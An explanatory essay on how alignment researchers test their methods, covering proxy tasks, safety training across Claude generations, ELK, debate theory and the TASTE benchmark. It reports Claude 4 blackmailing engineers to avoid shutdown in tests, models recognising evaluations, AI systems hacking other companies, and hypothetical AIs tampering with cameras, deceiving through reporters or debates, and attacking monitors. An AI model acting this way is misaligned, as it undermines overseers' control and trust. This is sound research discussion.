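The most awkward result came from work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests. Google DeepMind's researchers say that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to suppress such an abstract concept, but the autoencoders did no better than the single direction that Anthropic subtracted.

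The team still supports work that uses the method to find evidence that a model is scheming. It cut back its own basic research because the results didn't justify the effort the field was putting in. It doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence from the reconstruction scores.

This is a success for the empirical position, but the experiments settled only whether the technique beat simpler tools at particular jobs now. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would prove useful with time and investment. It wants such work tested on the same sort of task, but someone who values a complete account of a network for its use on very different future systems can reasonably reject that test.

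### Measuring transfer from one generation to the next

The best reply to the argument that proxy evidence is limited is that researchers can measure how well methods transfer. Today's models were future systems a year ago, so a researcher can record how well a method worked on one generation, check it on the next, and count how often the results carry over.

A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose someone starts by treating every rate at which results might carry over, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After s successful steps and no failures, their estimate for the next step should be (s + 1)/(s + 2). Five successes give 6/7, or 86%. With r at that value, unlimited passes would raise researcher B's confidence in the method from 20% to 64%. With four successes and one failure, r is 71% and B's confidence stops at 47%. Unlimited passes would take B to 90% only after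 34 successful steps in a row. Evidence from a few generations can therefore move a sceptic a long way without bringing researchers close to agreement. The calculation assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Anthropic's own safety training has failed in this way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat conversations. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it was not enough for Claude 4, which could also act through software tools. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown.

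The first fix was to train on scenarios that resembled the test. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI refused to misbehave lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Anthropic used this kind of training for Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate dropped almost to zero.

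The improvement was narrow. In situations far from the scenarios it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, none of which were trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training on material less like the tests generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI has no tools and isn't the one tempted to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) of these conversations improved behaviour on the blackmail-style tests as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on those tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The key step was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution,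 Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants the model to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail.

The empirical position needs a case where researchers could tell a repair that generalises from one that doesn't, and the record contains one. The researchers could tell the difference only because they had a second, broader test that they had not trained on. Two models with blackmail rates near zero would have looked equally safe on the first test alone.

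The comparison between generations doesn't isolate the effect of one method, because Anthropic changed much else between these models, including its data and rewards. The controlled experiments do isolate individual methods, but they used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 rather than a series of successive models. The broad audit is a proxy, with one AI judging another. The comparison also stops at the 4.6 models, and Anthropic has since built a fifth generation.

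### Where the tests run out

Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read what current models write and understand most of what they do. Researchers rely on this to build training data, check transcripts and decide whether a score is meaningful. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says nobody has solved it. His team spent much of 2025 on fuzzy tasks that are also hard, made little progress and doesn't really know why.

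Researchers at the same company don't quite agree on which problems have a usable score. Leike says progress on scalable oversight can be measured by the performance gap recovered, which is roughly how much of the gap between a poorly supervised model and a well supervised one a method closes. In work on automating the repair of alignment failures, Anthropic researchers count scalable oversight among the hard-to-supervise tasks, unlike deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), which have public benchmarks. Both may be right, because people can calculate the gap wherever they know the correct answers, but scalable oversight is meant for questions where they don't.

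When no decent proxy exists, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting until models improve enough to supply one. The team thinks it will be extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, but it doesn't know enough about what such models will look like to study them productively. Waiting has worked before. Researchers had theorised for years that models might behave differently when they recognised a test, but saw little of it before 2025. Within months of it appearing, they had a partial remedy for at least one model. But waiting works only if problems become visible some time before they become dangerous. The team responds that, if artificial general intelligence arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models. If it arrives later and looks different, the team still thinks that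 trying hard to understand the newest models is a robust strategy.

Success on a proxy can also mislead researchers, as it did in the blackmail training. Google DeepMind's team accepts this and tells researchers to regularly challenge their own proxies by asking what a good score could miss. To follow that advice, someone has to imagine how success on the proxy might not mean success on the goal, before anyone can check against the goal itself.

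Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, uses set tasks less than one might expect. Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The Sonnet work started when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several ways of doing so stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't change its behaviour, and the researchers had to keep experimenting to find out why. If they had tuned their method to produce more blackmail, they would have learned nothing from the blackmail rate. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to it, and only then applied the finding to tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak.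 A strict two-week limit with one extension might have ended that project too early.

Google DeepMind's team admires the work of Lindsey's group and attributes its success partly to early access to new models and partly to great research taste. The team thinks these advantages justify looser rules for the group than for most people. So even the main advocates of proxy tasks accept that, in some of the best work they know, researchers choose what to explore using the judgement that proxy tasks were supposed to check. The team also expects some readers to object that the biggest discoveries come from undirected exploration, and replies that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected exploration the field needs.

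Close colleagues can also draw different expectations from the same record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current language models pretty well aligned but said he was still very worried about future ones. Leike was among those who commented on the draft. Two months after it appeared, he wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that by September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing the same month that no lab had solved alignment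 and monitoring to a sufficient degree.

New evidence came in July, when AI that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged hacks by their own systems. The improving audit scores of 2025 had not ruled this out. An empirically minded researcher can reply that the method is working as it is supposed to, because people noticed the failures and can now work on them. Leike and Hubinger see the same models, often before anyone outside their company does, and they agree that current models are fairly well aligned and that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem. They seem to disagree about how much the state of current models should reassure anyone about superintelligence.

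## The view that theory can provide the test

Some alignment researchers hope to find mistakes in alignment proposals by argument, as mathematicians do with proofs, rather than by testing any present or future AI model. If that works, they could settle some of the disputes about what to work on without waiting for future AI systems to be built.

### Looking for a story in which a method fails

Paul Christiano wants training methods that avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ideas for avoiding it depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as how their behaviour will change as they grow. Christiano would like a method that works however those facts turn out, so he studies the worst case. In 2021 he described his research as alternating between thinking of a method and thinking of a plausible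 story in which it fails. One such story is enough for him to repair or replace the method. He also rejects any method that would make the AI much less useful or much more expensive, since a developer who used it would lose out to one who didn't.

Christiano's simplest example is an AI that learns from human ratings. The AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video would get the best rating. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that gains influence in ways they can't follow, then uses that influence to hack the cameras. The faked video could look better than any real outcome, so the AI would choose that plan. Christiano thinks this is likely eventually but far from certain. He can't find a contradiction between this story and what he knows about the world,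 and for his purposes that is enough to reject the method.

A researcher can often think of such a story within hours, but finding out how a method behaves in practice requires training a model and studying it. The story can also involve an AI far more capable than any that exists.

Stories can fail as well. One proposal was to search for the best model of the world that people can understand, and have them use it to label the AI's training data. Christiano objected that the best model might simulate the world atom by atom and read off what the cameras would record, without explicitly representing anything people care about. His story turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then replaced the atoms with a coarser model that was still unlike anything people use, and found that his objection still held.

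### One round with a guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied this method to a problem they considered central to alignment. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show next if the AI took a given sequence of actions. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each one by its predicted video. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video in which the diamond looks safe.

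The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So the researchers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The problem is to train the reporter to give answers that match the predictor's information.

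Christiano and colleagues treat this as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where that method fails. The builder starts with the obvious proposal, which is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

The breaker describes a simple world in which both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The people might have a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor might have one for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter, the "direct translator", would find the point that holds the diamond and check whether it lies inside the vault. But training could also produce a "human simulator", which ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and answers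 as a person who had seen only the actions and the video would.

Both reporters give the same answers on the easy cases, so the training data doesn't favour the honest one. If people mislabelled a few cases, the simulator would score better, because it would copy their mistakes. The reporters' answers differ only when the AI finds a plan good enough to fool people. The simulator then wrongly reports that the diamond is safe, so the breaker wins the round.

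The builder's next idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one of them. Observers who check only a few of the others will conclude that the camera is fine, so a reporter that imitates them now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. It does as well as the direct translator in training, but fails later, when the AI uses physics that no person knows.

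In a further round, AI assistants help people learn that physics. The breaker answers that ordinary training may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science could. For example, an AI that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain the folding. Other proposals keep the data the same but change how researchers score the reporter. ARC's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

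### What a counterexample settles

Christiano and colleagues had heard from many machine-learning researchers that theoretical alignment work lacked good feedback. They shared much of this concern, and expected many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out to be badly posed. They thought their game avoided this problem because they used only proposals and counterexamples that they believed they could make precise. When they tried to make an idea precise and couldn't, they treated that as a failure they could learn from.

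The rounds with the vault partly support this view. Without knowing what future AI will look like, we can see that two reporters give the same answers to every training question. Researchers A and B, who drew different conclusions from the same passes on a proxy test, should both accept this result.

But the counterexample shows only that the method lacks a guarantee. Christiano and his co-authors say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they found it plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer would be to translate what the predictor already knows. Someone who finds that very plausible can accept the counterexample and still bet on the method. The two sides would then disagree about how likely the failure is, and the game gives them no way to estimate that.

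Researchers may also disagree about which failures are realistic. No real network reasons with a single simple Bayes net. ARC answers that a complex predictor will probably sometimes reason this way, and that it would be strange for a training method to work in the complex case but fail in the simple one. Christiano adds that he hasn't seen any alignment method that works only because the model is complex. This is a good reason to take simple cases seriously, though it doesn't show how often a real network would behave like them. One reader who greatly admired Christiano's account of his method remarked that it is still a judgement call whether a story is plausible or a method is doomed.

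Christiano thinks some vagueness is acceptable in a new field. He notes that early researchers in modern cryptography told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. Alignment researchers don't have such definitions yet. ARC doesn't expect a formal account of what it means for a model to "know" something until somebody has solved the problem.

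A method that survives the game is harder to assess than one that fails. Suppose 30% of flawed methods have flaws that no person would think of. Then a search that finds nothing, however long it lasts, can multiply the odds that a method is sound by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which would raise a 50% probability to no more than 77%. Proxy tests had the same kind of ceiling because further searching can't reveal how many flaws are beyond human imagination.

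Christiano expects theory to produce, at best, some convincing arguments for a method and years of failed attempts to break it. Experiments would follow, and they may still turn up failures nobody foresaw. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method that looked as if it worked. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory had no big insights to offer and only experimental work mattered. Even if theory succeeded, he expected the practical work to take orders of magnitude more investment.

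### Proof as a score

A proof leaves less room for disagreement about what is plausible. Theorists have tried to prove results about debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AIs argue over a question and a person judges. In recursive versions, a debater splits a hard claim into easier ones, and the dispute narrows until it reaches something the person can check. The weakness is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can make a long argument with a hidden flaw, and the honest debater may need far more computing power to find the flaw than the dishonest one needed to hide it.

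*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out debate rules that get round this. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the flaw, and the prover can then challenge those probabilities. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

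The main assumption is stability, which means roughly that the answer must not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose a conclusion holds only if a hundred independent claims are all true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%. If each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%. This argument is unstable because few judges could tell a 99% claim from a 99.9% one. If the conclusion depended instead on the average reliability of a hundred witnesses, the same change would move it by less than one percentage point.

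Anyone with the training can check the theorem, so two schools of alignment research are unlikely to disagree about it for years. They can still disagree about whether real arguments are stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves open when stability is achievable, either in theory or in debates about messy questions that nobody has formalised. Training also has to bring the debaters to an equilibrium in which one plays its best strategy given that the other will respond as well as it can, and a proof about that equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it. One suggestion is to have debaters supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and to use debate for the fuzzier parts. That would be useful, but people's judgement is least reliable on those parts.

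In the earlier illustration, r was the probability that results on a proxy transfer to the target system. For a theorem, r becomes the probability that its assumptions hold for the target system. This is an improvement because the theorist has to write the assumptions down, and other researchers can then test some of them on current models. But a sceptic can still think the assumptions are unlikely to hold for the target system.

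ARC's more recent theory has a score that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. Suppose researchers want to know a network's average output over random inputs. They can estimate it by sampling, but they need a hundred times as many inputs to make the typical error ten times smaller. ARC looks for ways to calculate the average from the network's weights, and requires them to do at least as well as sampling. For one common type of network, it has an algorithm that reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. A method like this might one day help to detect behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. But ARC measures the algorithm's accuracy as an average over networks with random weights, and the networks people worry about are trained, so even this score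 is a proxy for how well the method would work on them.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith separates research that experiments or formal methods can check from the rest, which he calls conceptual. He is more hopeful about handing the checkable research to AIs, and would use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Deciding whether the vault fairly represents a real AI seems to be conceptual research.

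Good theory doesn't necessarily guide what people build, either. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, discusses debate and two similar proposals from around 2018. Their inventors went on to train language models on human ratings, the method in Christiano's first failure story. Ngo thinks that whatever theoretical merits the proposals had were "immediately decoupled" from this engineering.

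### Understanding as the test

Leo Gao wants a complete account of how networks work for much the same reason that Christiano wants a method that works even in the worst case, which is that it should still hold when the models change. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to fixing a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may piece together the wrong picture. A programmer who opens the same program in a debugger, which shows its inner workings as it runs, often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks looking inside a model matters most when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example when it may be scheming.

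Gao also thinks researchers can directly measure how well they understand a network. They write an explanation of what some part of it responds to, use the explanation to simulate that part's activity, and put the simulated values into the network. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Researchers can improve this score without deciding in advance which misbehaviour worries them, but it applies only to the network they have. Gao hopes patterns will recur, so that a complete account of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would teach people how to get one for its successor.

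One commenter doubted that full understanding was attainable, however patient the researchers. The commenter argued that even to answer one specific question about a network with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it overturns the answer, which means dealing with all of the network's detail. Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that methods requiring less work have a limit. These methods find a warning sign inside the model and train against it, which rewards the model for hiding the sign. On this view, a researcher who understood the cause of the warning sign could correct that cause instead.

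Ngo goes further than Gao. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its turn to proxy tasks, he objected to its whole way of choosing projects. The team wanted a story about how each project would help, preferably within ten years. Ngo replied that the most important breakthroughs almost never have such a story beforehand. He argued that Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it, and that the same was true of Darwin and evolution. He thinks researchers who have to justify everything by its likely impact will avoid the open-ended curiosity that often produces important science. In his history, he adds that such justifications are easy to invent, because the future could go in so many ways that researchers can usually find one in which their preferred project matters.

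Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, answered that the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can succeed in alignment should lean towards it. Shah and Ngo could both be right, if small steps account for most progress and a few unforeseeable ideas account for the largest jumps. But Newton and Darwin are poor evidence for how to choose projects now, because they are cases where following curiosity worked. An alignment researcher would need to know how many others followed their curiosity just as freely and found nothing.

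Ngo thinks incremental work could reduce the risk even without a deep theory, but that this would take luck, and that such work can also do harm. Part of what he wants from research is that, if it works, people will know so in advance. Shah thinks several current lines of work, such as monitoring the reasoning that models write down, could be what prevents a catastrophe. He accepts that people might not know beforehand that the problem was solved. So Ngo wants theory to provide the assurance that would otherwise have to come from a test on the target system, while Shah is willing to go without it.

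No theory yet provides the test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of reasoning and pursuing goals. Its guiding question was what people still couldn't solve even if alignment were far simpler. In the discussion under *What just happened*, an earlier part of Ngo's history, one commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. An early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AIs companies are now developing. Others replied that hardly anyone had seriously tried, compared with the effort put into deep learning.

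Ngo answers that physics must also have looked hopelessly messy before Newton, and life before Darwin. The greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody could have imagined beforehand that the world would fit them. So it is very hard to tell a messy subject from one that people don't yet understand, though he accepts that some subjects have stayed messy. A researcher who spends ten years looking for a theory of intelligence without finding one won't know which kind of subject it was.

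## What researchers disagree about when they judge the same proposals

Gao and Nanda's team have different projects, colleagues and deadlines, so it is hard to tell how much of their dispute comes from the missing test. Baig and colleagues ran something closer to a controlled comparison for TASTE, the benchmark they published in August 2026 to test whether AI models can judge safety research. They first had to measure how much human researchers agree with one another.

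### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. After several rounds of selection, most of them automated, 45 questions remained with three proposals each. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming AI might invent and that nobody had tested for. One proposal for answering it was to measure whether an AI attacks a monitoring system more successfully after reading records of its earlier runs there.

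The ten judges had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for the typical output of a language model, to 5, for something a full-time researcher might propose to fellows. For each question, four judges scored the proposals individually and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again.

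Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair. They left out ties, so people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
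| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after talking. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way even if the comparisons are independent. That makes it hard to tell how much discussion added to the 59% that confident researchers had already reached. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with the partner's first score gave 57%, so any real gain probably came from the conversation itself.

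Agreement was higher still, at 83%, when a confident researcher's two scores differed by at least two points, but this figure comes from only 18 comparisons.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the confident judgements with a gap of two points or more, added pairs of proposals from different questions, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. They tested the filters on the same judgements they filtered, so agreement might be lower on new proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. Without the four proposals that recur most often, agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs.

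The starting figure may also be low because many of the proposals were close in merit. Of the 1,071 scores the researchers gave, 776 were a 2 or a 3. The automated selection had already dropped the proposals it rated lowest, and people choosing between two proposals of nearly equal merit often differ without having any deep disagreement.

Baig and colleagues then gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, picking the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, but only 48% when it reasoned briefly. The others scored between 41% and 59%. With so few pairs, nearly all of these results are compatible with guessing. The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question, because they favoured the one that answered it more directly. Their instructions, like the human judges', were to ignore this. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it scored 69% on pairs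 from different questions and 31% on pairs from the same one.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models because, as one reader of the online announcement pointed out, the researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models didn't. Replying for Baig and colleagues, one of them accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

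### Where the disagreements came from

Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions. Fable 5 summarised the transcripts, listed causes of disagreement and assigned one main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The right-hand column here sorts the causes by what could settle them, which Baig and colleagues did not do.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
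| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise or how future AIs will behave | 23% | Experiments, some of them only on the target system |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Mostly no experiment |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More care |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | More care |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | More care |
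| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | More care |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

More care would settle about 37% of the disagreements. Evidence could settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, but only some of these disagreements require tests on future systems. A fellow can find out whether a detector trained on one kind of jailbreak will catch another by training and testing it. Nobody can yet find out whether an AI far more capable than today's will hide its reasoning. The list combines both kinds of disagreement, so the missing test accounts for only part of the 23%.

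The 21% of disagreements that are about weights are harder to classify. No experiment can tell people how much credit a novel project deserves compared with one that is likely to succeed. But people learn how tractable a project was by doing it, and how much a finding matters depends partly on what future AIs turn out to be like. A researcher who seems to care more about importance may actually expect a different future. If every disagreement about weights were really about facts, feedback of some kind could settle 44% of all disagreements. That share would pass half only if many of the unexplained cases were factual too.

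In one discussion, two researchers differed over a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model. One ranked it first because it was a simple, foundational step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied. After the discussion, the first researcher gave both proposals a 3, but neither researcher changed their ranking. They had different priorities, but the second had also brought up research that the first had not seen, so readers of the transcript could disagree about the main cause of the dispute. The results of both projects would not settle whether a simple first step should come before a more novel idea.

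Long disputes probably have a different mix of causes, because people who have argued for years have had time to correct their misreadings. If we leave out the unexplained cases and the causes that more care would remove, differing expectations about facts account for 23 points and differing priorities for 21. By this rough estimate, the two matter about equally in disagreements that last.

TASTE also made its judges' priorities more alike than those of researchers across the field. It asked all ten judges to imagine they were mentors choosing four-month projects for two fellows. The selection process favoured proposals that resembled the original human ones, which came from three empirical areas: scalable oversight, AI control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to) and the study of model organisms (AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw). The judges therefore didn't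 have to choose between, for example, a theory of agents and a monitoring tool. They also all came from either the MATS fellowship or the Constellation research centre. A panel that included theorists and researchers who reverse-engineer models would probably disagree more, both about priorities and about future AIs.

The judges spent only about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four discussing it, and they sometimes scored work outside their specialism. These conditions may have inflated the share of misreadings.

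It is less clear how much it matters that an AI wrote the proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier AI system in a real selection meeting for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, but nobody noticed that an AI had written them. However, the TASTE judges couldn't ask a proposal's author what a confusing sentence meant, which judges in an ordinary meeting can usually do.

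### Explanations that don't depend on the missing test

Researchers may want different things from their work. Suppose two of them agree that one project has a 50% chance of making AI-assisted fraud harder and a 1% chance of helping to prevent an AI takeover, and that another project has a 5% chance of each. The researcher who cares most about takeover will choose the second project, and the one who cares most about harm in the next few years will choose the first. They could still disagree about which project was the better choice after both had finished, and even after the target system had arrived.

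Teams may also collect people who already agree. A student impressed by reverse-engineering applies to a group that does it, and the group hires applicants whose ideas it likes. Few members would then raise the objections that outsiders find obvious, so disputes between groups could last even with plenty of evidence. TASTE gives this idea little support, since ten people from one community agreed at about chance level on individual proposals. But they may still share the larger assumptions that separate one school from another, which TASTE didn't vary. A direct test would have members of several teams score the same proposals to see whether people agree more with their own colleagues than with outsiders.

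Careers and funding could have a similar effect. A researcher who has spent five years on one approach has skills, papers and a reputation tied to it, and a funder who paid for it has reasons to keep believing in it. This can't explain the disagreement in TASTE, because the judges had no stake in the proposals, but it might explain why people stick to their positions later. Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after investing heavily in them, which is evidence against a strong version of the idea. But that team could move to other interpretability work more easily than a researcher whose whole grant depends on one technique.

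All three explanations imply that people will also disagree where good tests exist.

### Disagreement in a field with fast tests

Machine learning is a good place to check, because researchers can often compare a new method with older ones on a shared benchmark in days or weeks. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

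The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as for the final TASTE pairs, but the two aren't comparable. Conferences reject most submissions, so committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would agree on 65% of them. The real committees' agreement was only about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

A closer comparison is possible with the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to the 2014 scores:

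score = quality + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Here quality means whatever all the reviewers of a paper see in it. It had a variance of 1.28, and the reviewers' own opinions had a variance of 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Now suppose two reviewers each compare the same two papers. Their leniency cancels out, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that they prefer the same paper is

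1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50

This comes to about 67%, well above the 53% on TASTE. However, the NeurIPS reviewers read finished papers with results, and conference submissions vary widely in quality, both of which make agreement easier.

Research ideas in natural-language processing, a branch of machine learning with plenty of benchmarks, are a fairer comparison for TASTE. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a Stanford study in which reviewers of such ideas agreed with each other 56.1% of the time, only three percentage points more than on TASTE. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites a 2000 study in which reviewers in clinical neuroscience agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Low agreement about proposals is therefore weak evidence that a field lacks a test.

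The NeurIPS reviewers also seem to have disagreed for some of the same reasons. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers gave different weights to rigour, clarity, originality and significance. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed the area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, what the other committee had written about papers the two had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had caught a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, much as the TASTE judges misread proposals or didn't know the literature.

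The chairs commented on only 99 of the 203 papers, and the ones who replied may have been the most diligent. But they had little personal stake in the decisions and still rarely changed their minds after reading the opposing case, so people can evidently hold on to a judgement even when their career doesn't depend on it. The organisers also asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, and they disagreed about a third of the time. The co-authors probably knew the work better than any reviewer, so better information doesn't remove all disagreement about merit.

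Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it somewhat understated the disagreement. The field had fast tests throughout those nine years, but they don't seem to have made its reviewers more consistent.

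### What changes when results arrive

The lack of a test on future AI systems would matter more if it stopped people from settling their disagreements later. Two NeurIPS committees can disagree about a paper and never discuss it again, because other people try the method and either use it or don't.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the number of citations each paper received over the next seven years. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers. Among rejected papers the correlation was weak, at 0.22, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at predicting which papers would be highly cited.

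Citations partly reflect fashion. Alignment papers get cited too, but the people citing an alignment method can't first try it on the future AI systems it is meant for.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, observed the effect of results more directly. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one natural-language processing idea each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and expert reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing where the idea came from. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers had rated the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 on average for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI's ideas averaged 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. With so few projects, the final gap could be chance, but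 the AI ideas' scores fell by significantly more than the human ones.

For most measures, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Some of that mismatch must be ordinary noise between reviewers. Even so, early judgements were poor guides to later ones in a field with fast tests, and about a hundred hours of work per idea erased the AI's apparent lead. Si and colleagues compared average scores, so individual reviewers may have disagreed with each other as much as before.

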